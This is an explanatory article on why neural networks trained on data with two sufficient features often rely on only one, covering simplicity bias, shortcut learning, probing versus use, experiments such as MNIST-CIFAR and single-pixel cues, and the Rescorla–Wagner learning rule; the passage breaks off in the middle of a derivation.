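# Neural networks that ignore one of two informative features

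## Two sufficient features and how reliance on each is measured

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as an image into a score for each possible label. Training adjusts the weights until the scores match the labels of a set of examples. Often, more than one property of those examples is enough to predict the label. Suppose every training image shows either a red square labelled A or a green circle labelled B. A network can separate A from B by colour, by shape or by both. Any of these solves the task, so accuracy on the training images doesn't show which one the network learned.

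Colour and shape are *features* here (many papers call them cues), meaning properties of the input that carry information about the label. Each is also a *sufficient feature*, because a network could solve the training task with it alone. In this example both features occupy the same pixels. In other experiments each has its own *input channel*, a separate part of the input. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) placed a handwritten digit above a photograph in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. When input channels carry different kinds of data, such as images and sound or text, each is called a *modality*. *Reliance* on a feature is how much the network's output changes when someone changes that feature or makes it uninformative. A *neglected feature* is informative, but the trained network's output hardly depends on it.

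Whether a network uses a feature depends partly on the feature's *predictivity*, which is how often it indicates the correct label in the training data. Colour and shape in the example are both 100% predictive. It also depends on the feature's *availability*, which is how easily a network can extract and use it, apart from its predictivity. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the second term because networks sometimes favour one of two equally predictive features, and at times even the less predictive one. For example, an object that fills half the image is probably more available than one that covers a few pixels.

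### Why loss and test accuracy cannot tell

Neither training loss nor test accuracy shows which feature a network relies on. The training loss, the number that training reduces, depends only on the network's scores for the training images, which are all red squares or green circles. A colour-only network gets every one right, and so does a shape-only network. A network that adds up evidence from both features may reach a slightly lower loss because its scores are more confident, but a colour-only network can match it with larger weights. The test set is usually a random portion of the same data, held back from training, so it contains the same two pairings.

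*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the set of weights that classify every combination of colour and shape by colour from the set that classify every combination by shape. Both sets lie inside the larger set of weights that solve the paired training data. They do not overlap, because no function can give a red circle both label A and label B.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses a toy experiment to show that a good test score can be misleading. The researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons in the other two corners. The network could have classified these images by outline, number of white pixels or location alone. It did well on new images of the same kind, but fell to random guessing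 once the researchers broke the link between object and location.

### Three measurements

*Randomised accuracy* is measured by shuffling the colours among a set of test images, so that colour no longer carries information, while leaving the shapes and labels unchanged. About half the squares stay red and half turn green, so the accuracy of a colour-only network drops to 50%, which is chance for two labels. Shuffling the shapes instead leaves its accuracy at 100%. Low randomised accuracy therefore suggests reliance on the shuffled feature. Scimeca and colleagues measure much the same quantity differently. They test on all combinations of the features in equal numbers and score the answers twice, once against the labels that colour implies and once against those that shape implies. They also prove that a network with a perfect score for one feature must score exactly 1/*L* for the other, where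 *L* is the number of labels.

A *cue-conflict test* uses only inputs whose two features indicate different labels, here the red circles and green squares, and records which feature the network's answer matches. A colour-only network labels every red circle A.

*Decodability* is how accurately a simple classifier can identify a feature from a network's activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes on the way to an output. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, measured it by freezing a trained network and training a one-layer classifier, usually called a probe, to identify the shape, colour or texture from its activations.

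The table shows the results three hypothetical networks would produce. The third network scores each input by adding two points for red and one for a square, and subtracting two for green and one for a circle. It outputs A when the total is positive.

| Test | Colour only | Shape only | Both, colour counting double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy with colour shuffled | 50% | 100% | 50% |
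| Accuracy with shape shuffled | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Conflicting images labelled by colour | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Decodability of shape | anywhere from 50% to 100% | high | high |

The first and third networks have identical figures in the first four rows, but the third depends on shape. Its score is +3 for a red square and +1 for a red circle. Shape never changes the score enough to change the label, so someone looking only at accuracy would conclude that the network ignores shape completely. Shah and colleagues avoid this mistake by comparing the raw scores, or logits, before and after the shuffle. They describe a network as invariant to a feature only if the whole distribution of scores stays essentially the same. When a study reports only accuracies, it is safer to conclude just that the feature does not decide the label.

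### Harder cases: photographs

Features are harder to swap in natural photographs than colour is in synthetic images, and this has caused problems for the best-known cue-conflict test. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface texture of another, to make 1,280 pictures such as a cat with elephant skin. They showed these to people and to convolutional neural networks (CNNs, which apply the same small filters across the whole image) trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, ResNet-50, a standard CNN, followed shape in 22.1% of cases, compared with 95.9% for people.

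That score is a ratio that leaves out every answer matching neither feature. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network with 8% shape accuracy and 2% texture accuracy gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. When they tested ImageNet-trained CNNs on these pictures and allowed any of the networks' labels as an answer, on average 4% of answers matched the shape and 21% matched the texture, so about three-quarters matched neither.

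The feature that decides a network's answer when two features conflict may not be the one it relies on most for ordinary images. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, degraded one feature at a time instead of setting two against each other. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the image into small patches and shuffled them, which destroys local shape. They concluded that such networks depend mainly on local shape. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, objected that the two operations may remove different amounts of useful information. They compared blurring with a smooth distortion of shape, at settings they estimated would reduce the separation between categories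 equally. All five CNNs lost more accuracy from blurring, which suggests that the networks rely more on texture.

Conclusions about ImageNet networks therefore depend on how reliance is measured, and the latest correction depends on one particular estimate of damage. Synthetic data with two features largely avoid this problem, because shuffling one feature removes all of its label information and none of the other's. But a red circle is still a new kind of image for the network, so the test measures how the learned rule extends beyond the training data.

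### Represented is not the same as used

A high probe score does not show that a network uses a feature. Hermann and Lampinen decoded colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an early CNN. Its random weights had preserved the colour information, but the network had not learned any rule that could rely on it. Probe scores and use can also differ in trained networks. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that probes on the convolutional layers of an ImageNet-trained AlexNet identified shape with 77.9% accuracy and texture with 65.6%, although the network's own answers favoured texture.

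Probes can also understate how much a network relies on a feature. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) tested networks that count objects in images by replacing some internal activations with those from another image and checking whether the answer changed. Replacing middle-layer activations could change the answer even when probes recovered little from them. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from some activations that had no effect on the answer when replaced.

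Probes can also mislead when the two features are correlated. A probe for shape trained only on red squares and green circles can score 100% by using colour. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) demonstrates this with a representation that lacked the probed feature. The probe's accuracy was about 50% when that feature was uncorrelated with the main one, and it rose as the correlation grew. Probes therefore need images in which the two features vary independently.

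### Gradient descent, margin and the neural tangent kernel

Explanations of neglect start from the training procedure. *Gradient descent* computes how the loss changes with each weight, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does this with a small batch of examples at a time. The usual loss for classification is *cross-entropy*. With labels coded as *y* = +1 or −1 and a score *f*(*x*), the loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−*y f*(*x*))). The size of its slope with respect to the score is 1/(1 + e^(*y f*(*x*))), which is also the probability that the network gives to the wrong label. The slope is 0.5 at a score of 0, 0.12 at a score of 2 in the right direction, and below 0.007 at 5. Examples that the network already classifies correctly and with confidence therefore hardly move the weights, whatever other features they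 contain. In *gradient starvation*, one feature gets little training signal because the network already classifies the examples correctly using another.

The *margin* of a classifier is the smallest distance from any training example to its decision boundary, the surface where the answer changes. Suppose colour is on one axis and shape on the other, with red squares at (1, 1) and green circles at (−1, −1). A boundary that depends on colour alone has a margin of 1, while a diagonal boundary that gives both features equal weight has a margin of √2, about 1.41. Shah and colleagues start from earlier proofs that SGD takes a linear network towards the boundary with the largest margin, provided that a flat boundary can separate the classes. On this theory the network should use both features, so complete neglect of one is puzzling. Using both helps less when the features differ in scale. If the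 colour values are ±3 and the shape values stay at ±1, the largest possible margin is about 3.16, and a colour-only boundary already achieves 3. One proposed explanation for the neglect is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of trained networks to rely on features that a simpler function can use.

The *neural tangent kernel* (NTK) describes how a training step on one input changes the score of another. Each input has a list of the slopes of its score with respect to all the weights, and the NTK of two inputs is the dot product of their lists. When it is large and positive, a step that raises one score also raises the other. Hermann and colleagues take the NTK from a 2018 paper by Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler. They use it because training a very wide network is close to regression with a fixed kernel, which mathematicians can often solve exactly. For a linear classifier, the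 kernel is the dot product of the inputs. With colour at ±3 and shape at ±1, a red square has a kernel value of 8 with a red circle and −8 with a green square, so training on red squares also pushes red circles towards A and green squares towards B. The fixed-kernel approximation assumes that the weights stay near their starting values, which may not be true in networks of ordinary width.

### Neglect and shortcut learning

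Much of the relevant research is on *shortcut learning*. Geirhos and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on ordinary test data but fails under a *distribution shift*, a change between training and use in how inputs, features and labels are related. For example, a network that recognises cows by the grass around them fails when the cow stands on a beach. The preferred feature in such cases is usually the less reliable one. Hermann and colleagues define a shortcut feature as one that is more available but less predictive than the core feature, and shortcut bias as relying on it more than a statistically optimal classifier would.

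A network can neglect a sufficient feature without such a difference in reliability. Colour and shape predict the label equally well, and nothing in the training data marks either as the intended feature. Some formal definitions of shortcut learning exclude this case. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, require a spurious feature to carry information during training that the core feature lacks, and to carry none in later use. Colour fails the first condition because it adds no information about the label once the shape is known. Other definitions may set different conditions, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers still have no unified definition.

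While the pairing holds, a colour-only network makes no more mistakes than any other. If red circles later appear and are labelled B, the colour-only network misclassifies them, and people will call colour a shortcut. If they are labelled A instead, the colour-only network is right and the shape-only network misclassifies them.

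## Experiments in which either feature would suffice

Researchers can test how a network uses two sufficient features by building the training data themselves, so that they know what each feature is and how well it predicts the label. In the most extreme results, reported by Shah and colleagues, networks relied entirely on the simplest feature, even with 249 other sufficient features in the data. Experiments with colours, textures and single pixels show the same tendency, although networks do not always ignore the other features completely.

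### Linear and slab features

Most of the data in these experiments are lists of 50 numbers, with one feature per number. A *linear* feature has values between 0.1 and 1 for all examples with one label and between −1 and −0.1 for all examples with the other, so a single cut-off at zero separates them. For a *k-slab* feature, the two labels alternate along the number line in *k* separate bands. With three bands, one label has the middle band and the other has both outer bands. No single cut-off can separate these, but the score |*x*| − *c*, whose graph has two straight pieces, can for a suitable *c*, because it is positive at both ends and negative in the middle.

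Shah and colleagues define the simplicity of a feature as the smallest number of straight pieces a classifier needs to reach the best accuracy the feature allows. A linear feature needs one piece and a *k*-slab feature needs *k* − 1, so a five-slab feature needs four. They wanted a precise definition because earlier work on simplicity bias had left "simple" vague.

The bands of each slab feature are symmetric about zero, so the feature's average value is zero for both labels. For five and seven slabs, the researchers adjusted how often examples fall in the outermost bands so that both labels had the same variance. A network therefore can't use the average or variance to tell the labels apart and has to find the alternating pattern. The researchers also rotated the data at random, so that each input number was a mixture of all the features.

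They trained fully connected networks, CNNs and recurrent networks (which read the input as a sequence) on one linear feature and 49 five-slab features. To measure reliance, they shuffled either the linear feature or all 49 slab features, then used the area under the precision–recall curve (AUC) to measure how well the networks' scores still ranked examples of one label above examples of the other. The AUC is 1.0 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for a random one when the labels are equally common. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the AUC to about 0.5. Shuffling all the slab features left it at 1.0 and the distribution of the scores essentially unchanged, so these networks pass the strict test for invariance.

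The networks could learn the slab features. When the researchers removed the linear feature, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy using slabs. Adding more slab features did not make networks use them. A network with 2,000 hidden units, trained on one linear feature and 249 slab features, kept an AUC of 1.0 when all the slab features were shuffled, but its AUC fell to 0.5 when only the linear feature was shuffled.

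The networks also preferred the simplest feature when none was linear. In a second dataset, with one five-slab feature and 49 seven-slab features, they used only the five-slab feature, though they had ignored a five-slab feature when a linear one was available. Whether the networks used a feature therefore depended on how simple it was relative to the alternatives.

The researchers tried three optimisers, four activation functions, a penalty on large weights, and dropout, which switches off random units during training. They also varied the random starting weights from a tenth to ten times their usual size. The networks still used only the simplest feature. The researchers also proved that a network with one hidden layer, when trained on a linear and a three-slab feature, comes to rely on the linear one.

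Starting weights mattered only when they already encoded a slab feature. The researchers took a network that classified by slabs, mixed its weights with random ones in various proportions, and trained each mixture on data that now included a linear feature. When the slab network made up half of the mixture or less, the trained network used only the linear feature. When it made up more, the trained network still relied somewhat on slabs, but much less than at the start. Even the unmixed slab network began to use the linear feature as well.

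### A digit above a vehicle

The same researchers made an image version by combining two standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories). In the resulting dataset, MNIST-CIFAR, every image with one label has a 0 above a car, and every image with the other has a 1 above a truck. Four CNNs trained on 50,000 such images all classified by the digit alone.

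| Training data | Simple feature | Complex features | AUC with simple feature shuffled | AUC with complex features shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 numbers | One linear | 49 five-slab | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| 50 numbers | One five-slab | 49 seven-slab | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | Digit | Vehicle | 0.50–0.52 | 1.00 |

One of the four, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained to tell the cars from the trucks without the digits, so it could learn the vehicle feature. In practice, the vehicle was slightly less useful to it than the digit, which supports almost perfect accuracy. The result was the same with the digits 1 and 4, and with aeroplanes and ships in place of cars and trucks.

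Later work has reproduced this result. In *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026), a standard network trained on MNIST-CIFAR had an accuracy of 48.05% with the digits shuffled and 99.85% with the photographs shuffled. Adding a training penalty designed to favour simple functions hardly changed either figure. *Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging* (2025) used a version of the dataset to study self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from images without labels. When training used the digit as an extra source of information, standard methods appeared to concentrate even more on it. However, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a way to find networks that do use the photograph.

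### When the simple feature is less accurate

Shah and colleagues also tested a simple feature that was less accurate than the complex ones. In a tenth of the examples, they drew the linear feature's value at random from between −0.1 and 0.1, whatever the label. A cut-off at zero classifies about half of these correctly, so the linear feature alone allows at most 95% accuracy. The other 49 features were seven-slab, and each predicted the label perfectly.

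The researchers trained fully connected networks of six sizes and tried 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight penalty for each size. The best networks scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new data, but about 50% after the linear feature was shuffled. Networks of the same sizes reached about 100% when trained on the slab features alone.

The networks' 95% accuracy is no better than the linear feature alone allows. That feature is useless in the noisy tenth of the data, where a network that also made good use of the slabs would have classified more than half of the examples correctly. On the training examples, though, the networks scored between 98.4% and 99.9%, so they had fitted many of the noisy examples without learning the slab rule that would have classified new ones too.

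This result is harder to explain than the previous ones because the linear feature left errors that the slabs could have removed. It also shows that simplicity bias can reduce accuracy on data of the same kind as the training data. But Shah and colleagues note that their search doesn't prove that SGD can never find the better solution.

### Attacks, ensembles and adversarial training

Relying on one feature makes a network easier to fool. A classifier that averaged the evidence from all *d* features would have a margin that grows with √*d*, and an attacker would have to alter a large share of the features to change its prediction. If the network uses only one feature, the attacker only has to alter that one. Shah and colleagues demonstrated this with universal adversarial perturbations, which are single small changes that cause errors when added to many inputs. Although the perturbations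 were free to alter any feature, 99.6% of the perturbation fell on the linear feature in the first dataset, 99.9% on the five-slab feature in the second, and 99.3% on the digit in MNIST-CIFAR. On the synthetic data, essentially the same perturbation fooled the fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks.

The same neglect can hide changes in the data. Shuffling every complex feature leaves the distribution of the network's scores the same, so a monitor that checks for unusual scores or low confidence won't detect the change.

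Combining several networks in an ensemble improved accuracy when all the features were equally simple, but not when one was simpler than the others. On data with only five-slab features, networks starting from different random weights came to rely on different features. Each had too few training examples to learn its features well and scored about 75%, but averaging the answers of ten networks raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. In a second test, the data had a linear feature with 50% noise alongside perfect seven-slab features. Every network relied on the linear feature and made mistakes on the same examples, so ensembles of three, five and ten networks all stayed at 75%.

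Adversarial training, in which the network learns from inputs altered to make it fail, should in principle encourage the use of more features. The researchers tested this on data that combined ten five-slab features with narrow gaps between the bands and ten seven-slab features with gaps three times as wide. A classifier using all twenty could withstand any perturbation up to about 0.62, compared with 0.30 for one using only the five-slab features. The larger networks learned to withstand perturbations of up to 0.25 by combining several five-slab features. At 0.30 and above, they would have needed the seven-slab features as well, but training failed, leaving accuracy at 50%.

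Adversarial training on MNIST-CIFAR raised accuracy under attack from almost zero to between 98% and 99%. Shah and colleagues conclude that the networks still ignored the vehicle photographs, but a column in the supporting table appears to be mislabelled. It is labelled as accuracy with the photographs shuffled, and its values are near 50%, which would mean that the networks depended on the photographs. Normally trained networks have similar values in that column, but elsewhere the paper reports a perfect AUC for them under the same shuffle. The column probably shows accuracy with the digits shuffled. If so, the networks needed the digits, but the evidence that they ignored the photographs is weaker than in the other experiments.

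### Colour, shape and texture

Hermann and Lampinen used features more like those of ordinary photographs. Each of their Trifeature images shows one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours, at a random position and angle. There are 100 versions of each combination, making 100,000 images. For the experiments with two sufficient features, they chose images in which, for example, each shape had its own colour, such as red for triangles, and texture varied freely.

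The researchers trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images in which either of two features was enough to predict the label, then tested how well each feature could be decoded from the activations. After training with shape and colour paired, colour was almost perfectly decodable from AlexNet and shape was considerably less so. With shape and texture paired, shape was more decodable than texture. The order was the same in both cases for ResNet-50. The researchers didn't pair colour with texture, so the ranking of colour over shape over texture combines two separate comparisons.

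The ranking matched how easily the features could be decoded from the untrained networks, where colour was easiest, then shape, then texture. This suggests that probing a network before training could predict, with little compute, which feature it will favour. Two pairs of features are not much evidence, since random guessing would get both right a quarter of the time. But the prediction also held in a separate experiment with a different kind of data.

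In one experiment, Hermann and Lampinen trained a small five-layer network on inputs of 32 binary digits. Half of the digits carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract. The other half carried a hard feature, which requires computing XOR (whether two values differ). No single linear layer can do this. They kept the predictivity of the hard feature at 0.9 and varied the predictivity of the easy feature from 0.5, which is chance, to 1. They measured the network's reliance on each feature by making one feature at a time uninformative.

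When the easy feature was a poor predictor, the network used the hard one, which shows that 256 training examples were enough to learn it. But when the easy feature's predictivity was 0.8, the network already relied on it more than on the hard feature. As with the noisy linear feature, the network preferred the less accurate feature. The easy feature was again more decodable before training.

In another Trifeature experiment, one feature always gave the right category, while a second matched the category in 10% to 90% of the images. Training made the second feature slightly more decodable when it matched in 90% of the images. At lower levels, the feature was no more decodable after training than before, and often less.

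### What remains of the neglected feature

A feature can be decodable from a network's activations without being used to compute the output. Suppose the last layer computes a score *w* · *h*, where *h* is the list of activations and *w* is a list of weights. If changing the shape in the image moves *h* in a direction *u* for which *w* · *u* = 0, the score stays the same. A probe that measures *h* along *u* can still identify the shape.

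The two main sets of results come from different networks and data, and they measure different things. Shah and colleagues found that outputs did not respond to the complex features, but they did not measure what the hidden layers contained, so the vehicle may still have been present in the network's activations. In the Trifeature experiments, Hermann and Lampinen found that neglected features were often still partly decodable. This does not show that shape still influenced the answer when colour was available, because they did not measure how far the networks' answers depended on the neglected features.

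A neglected feature may be *unused*, meaning that it can be decoded from the network about as well as before training but the output doesn't depend on it. It may instead be *suppressed*, meaning that training has made it harder to decode than it was in the untrained network. Hermann and Lampinen found suppression in several cases where the neglected feature predicted the label perfectly. When AlexNet was trained with colour and shape paired, shape was less decodable than in the untrained network in both the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected layer. Texture was also less decodable than in the untrained network in the last convolutional layer when it was paired with shape.

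Features unrelated to the label behaved similarly. Training made them less decodable, but their decodability stayed above chance. It was highest in the last convolutional layer and declined towards the output. Being perfectly informative therefore did not stop a feature from becoming less decodable once the network had learned to classify by another.

In the binary experiment, by contrast, the hard feature was decodable only when the network was using it, and more powerful non-linear probes recovered it hardly any better. Yet even when the feature was uninformative, probes could decode a single digit from that half of the input with about 80% accuracy. Much of the raw information had passed through the network, but the network had not combined it into the feature, so there was no computed feature to suppress or leave unused. The vehicles in MNIST-CIFAR may be a similar case, in which information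 about the photograph survives in some layers but the network never computes the difference between a car and a truck. Probing those networks would test this.

Even when a network has to learn both features, the easy one explains more of the variation in its activations. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to report several independent features through separate outputs. One feature was the value of a single binary input, and another was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even. The networks learned both perfectly. The researchers then measured how much of the variation in the layer just before the output each feature explained.

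The easy feature explained far more of the variation in the network's activations than the hard one. Its share kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while performance on the hard feature was improving. A plot of the two main directions of variation showed two clusters, separated entirely by the easy feature, so a reader of that plot alone could easily conclude that the network had ignored the hard one. By altering the activations, the researchers could flip the answer for either feature without affecting the answer for the other, which confirmed that the network used both. Flipping the answer for the hard feature took a much smaller change than flipping the answer for the easy one.

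Learning order explained part of the gap. When the researchers taught a network the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. They then counted every pattern in the four relevant inputs, because a network can build the hard feature from intermediate steps in several ways. With both adjustments, the gap disappeared and sometimes reversed slightly.

There were exceptions. CNNs without residual connections represented colour most strongly. ResNets, whose residual connections add a layer's input to its output, represented shape most strongly, even though they still learned colour first. ResNets did not represent shape most strongly in a task with three objects per image and only two possible answers for each feature. With moderate dropout and the Adam optimiser, fully trained networks slightly favoured the hard feature. The strength of a feature's representation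 is therefore a poor guide to how much a network uses it, and the feature learned first is not always the one represented most strongly.

### One pixel against a whole object

A network can neglect the feature that people would find far more obvious. In *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020) enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs to 224 by 224 pixels and changed one pixel in each. The pixel's position and colour depended on the photograph's category, with a little variation, so it was in roughly one place for aeroplanes and another for horses. The researchers then trained two CNNs pretrained on ImageNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-101, on these images.

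VGG-16 and ResNet-101 were both almost perfect on new images that contained the pixel assigned to their category. When the pixel came from another category, accuracy fell to chance (10%) or below, because the networks tended to name the pixel's category. With no added pixel, VGG-16 was close to chance and ResNet-101 did somewhat better, which suggests that ResNet-101 had learned a little from the rest of the image. Networks also relied mainly on noise instead of the objects when either of two kinds of faint noise, with statistics that depended on the category, was added across the whole image.

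The pixel was more predictive than the object in practice. A network trained on unaltered photographs reached about 90% accuracy in these experiments, while the pixel allowed almost perfect accuracy. The object was still predictive enough that it is striking for a network to ignore it completely.

Two further experiments tested whether knowledge of the objects would carry over. In one, the pixel appeared in only three of the ten categories. VGG-16 learned to recognise the other seven by their ordinary appearance, with nearly 90% accuracy, but still depended entirely on the pixel for the three that had it. In the other, the network first learned all ten categories from unaltered photographs and then continued training with the pixel added. By the end, its accuracy had fallen from about 90% to near chance on photographs without the pixel, and was 0% on photographs with another category's pixel.

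This loss was greater than in the experiment that started with slab-trained weights, where the network still relied partly on the slabs. One possible reason is that the slab network made almost no errors at the start, so training changed it little, whereas the photograph network was still wrong about 10% of the time and could correct those errors by using the pixel. The experiments don't show whether the network had suppressed information about the objects' appearance or merely stopped using it, because the researchers tested only its answers.

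The pixel reduced accuracy even when some training images lacked it. When 90% of the training images had the pixel, accuracy on images without it was around 70%. When 70% of the training images had it, accuracy still had not fully recovered to the usual 90%. A penalty on large weights, which often helps a network generalise, lowered accuracy further.

Malhotra and colleagues reduced the network's reliance on the pixel by replacing the learned filters in the first layer of VGG-16 with fixed Gabor filters, which respond to edges of a particular width and orientation, much as cells in the early visual cortex do. These filters remove much of the fine detail that makes a single pixel detectable. The network then performed similarly with the right pixel, the wrong one or none, but its accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from about 95% to 70%. Malhotra and colleagues point out that a larger predictive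 mark would pass through the filters, and the network would probably use it. The change made the pixel less available but did not give the network a general preference for shape.

### People also learn one feature

People also often ignore one of two sufficient features, but usually not the one that networks ignore. Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, taught people and CNNs to sort artificial objects into five categories. Each object consisted of coloured patches arranged into segments, and both its overall shape and a second feature indicated its category. The second feature was the location of one patch, the colour of one segment, the average size of the patches, or the colour of the whole object. Each pairing of shape with a second feature had 25 participants.

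In the first three pairings, participants relied on shape. When shape was missing, they performed at chance, choosing the correct one of five categories 20% to 24% of the time. When the second feature was the colour of the whole object, 12 participants relied mainly on shape and 13 mainly on colour. Averaging their results would have falsely suggested that individual participants used both features.

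The CNN, a ResNet-50 trained first on ImageNet, favoured the other feature over shape in all four pairings, though it still scored above chance from shape alone in three of them. The researchers calculated that an ideal statistical learner with no initial preferences would use both features when given the same examples.

The researchers then removed the shape from 20% of the training images, making it less predictive than the other feature. The CNN then relied almost entirely on the other feature. Participants continued to rely on shape in the first three pairings, but in the fourth the number who did so fell from 12 to 7. Training the CNN beforehand on pictures designed to encourage the use of shape helped it to use shape when both features were equally predictive, but it reverted to the other feature when shape became less reliable. This happened even when the researchers froze 49 of its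 50 layers and trained only the last, so the frozen layers must still have carried enough information about colour, size and location for a new final layer to use.

People and networks also seem to ignore features for different reasons. When the researchers removed shape, the CNN learned every remaining feature. People quickly learned the colour of the whole object and made some progress with patch size, but stayed at chance with the location of a patch or the colour of a segment. Telling a new group which feature to look for, and giving them more time and a larger reward, didn't help. So the participants had ignored some features they couldn't learn to use in this task, while the networks ignored features they could learn. The participants also had a lifetime of experience with shapes, far more than a few sets of training images provide.

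### What artificial data can and cannot establish

Constructed datasets help researchers rule out other explanations for why a network neglects a feature. They can train a network on that feature alone to confirm that it is learnable, then show that the network ignores it when a simpler feature is present. But the design of the data limits how widely the results apply.

The slab features are an extreme case because their average and variance are the same for both labels, which gives a network very little to learn from at first. Real features such as shape probably offer partial clues much earlier in training, so a network could learn them alongside colour. The synthetic features are also independent of each other once the label is known, whereas shape and texture in a photograph share the same pixels, and learning about an object's edges may help with both.

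MNIST-CIFAR is more realistic than the synthetic datasets, but simplicity is less precisely defined for its features. Nobody has counted the straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate cars from trucks, so the digit is simpler only by analogy with the synthetic features. Zeros and ones also vary much less than vehicles, and networks classify them more accurately. The experiment shows that CNNs use the digit and ignore the vehicle, but not which of these differences is responsible.

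Shah and colleagues present the wider importance of their results as a conjecture. Five years later, *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) noted that earlier ways of measuring simplicity bias, including comparisons of accuracy on different features, depend on carefully controlled datasets. It proposed a frequency-based measure for studying the bias in ordinary image tasks.

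It is also uncertain how often ordinary data contain two features this reliable. Malhotra and colleagues suspect that standard image collections contain accidental cues like their pixel, because people assembled the collections under particular conditions and for particular purposes. But they acknowledge that it is unclear how common such cues are in ImageNet or CIFAR-10, and in their own experiments networks relied less on the pixel when fewer training images contained it.

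## How learning one feature weakens the training signal for the other

Animals can also neglect one of two informative cues. If a loud tone and a dim light both come before an electric shock, a rat usually learns less about the light than it would have learned from the light alone. Ivan Pavlov described this effect, called *overshadowing*, early in the twentieth century. In *blocking*, the animal learns one cue first. In the late 1960s, Leon Kamin taught rats that a noise predicted a shock, then played the noise together with a light before the same shock. The rats later showed little fear of the light alone, whereas rats that had skipped the first stage did fear it. The light was enough to predict the shock in the second stage, but the rats already expected the shock from the noise.

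In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule that predicts both effects. Each cue has an associative strength *V*, and every trial changes the strength of each cue *i* that is present by

Δ*V*ᵢ = *α*ᵢ*β*(*λ* − Σ*V*)

Here *α*ᵢ is how noticeable the cue is, *β* is a learning rate that depends on the outcome, *λ* is the total strength the outcome can support, and Σ*V* is the summed strength of all the cues present. The part in brackets is the prediction error. All the cues share it, so learning about one cue leaves less error for learning about the others.

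Suppose *λ* is 1 and *αβ* is 0.4 for the tone and 0.1 for the light. On the first trial the error is 1, so the strengths rise to 0.4 and 0.1. On the second trial the error is 0.5, so they rise to 0.6 and 0.15. They eventually settle at 0.8 and 0.2. The light would have reached 1 by itself, and its lower strength when trained with the tone is called overshadowing. In blocking, the tone has already reached 1 before the light first appears, so the error is zero and the light's strength stays at zero.

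Gradient descent on a one-layer network with a squared-error loss follows the same rule. Modern classifiers differ in their loss and their depth. With cross-entropy, the shared error shrinks as the network becomes more confident but never reaches zero, so learning about a second feature slows but doesn't stop. Extra layers also make the competition between features much more uneven, as a small example shows.

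### One layer: the features share the work

Suppose every example has a label *y* of +1 or −1, a strong feature *x*₁ = *y* and a weak feature *x*₂ = 0.5*y*. Either feature alone is enough to predict the label. A one-layer network computes the score *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and both weights start at zero.

The score in the correct direction is *m* = *w*₁ + 0.5*w*₂, which is the same for every example. The size of the loss's slope, *g* = 1/(1 + e^*m*), serves as the prediction error. Gradient descent multiplies *g* by each feature's value, so *w*₁ grows at the rate *g* and *w*₂ at the rate 0.5*g*. The first weight is therefore always twice the second.

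The strong feature contributes *w*₁ to the score and the weak one contributes 0.5*w*₂, always in a ratio of 4 to 1. As with the tone and the light, this is because a feature's value affects both how fast its weight grows and how much that weight adds to the score. When the strong feature contributes 5, the overshadowed weak feature still contributes 1.25. It would have contributed about 4.6 after the same training time if the strong feature had been absent.

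### Two layers: one feature nearly excludes the other

Each feature now has its own path through two layers. The network multiplies feature *i* by a first-layer weight *a*ᵢ and then by a second-layer weight *b*ᵢ, so the effective weight is *u*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ. All four weights start at 0.1, so both effective weights start at 0.01.

The gradient for *a*ᵢ now contains *b*ᵢ, and the gradient for *b*ᵢ contains *a*ᵢ. If *s*ᵢ is the strength of the feature (1 or 0.5), *a*ᵢ grows at the rate *b*ᵢ*s*ᵢ*g* and *b*ᵢ at the rate *a*ᵢ*s*ᵢ*g*. The two weights on a path start equal and stay equal, so the effective weight grows at the rate

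d*u*ᵢ/d*t* = 2*s*ᵢ*g* *u*ᵢ

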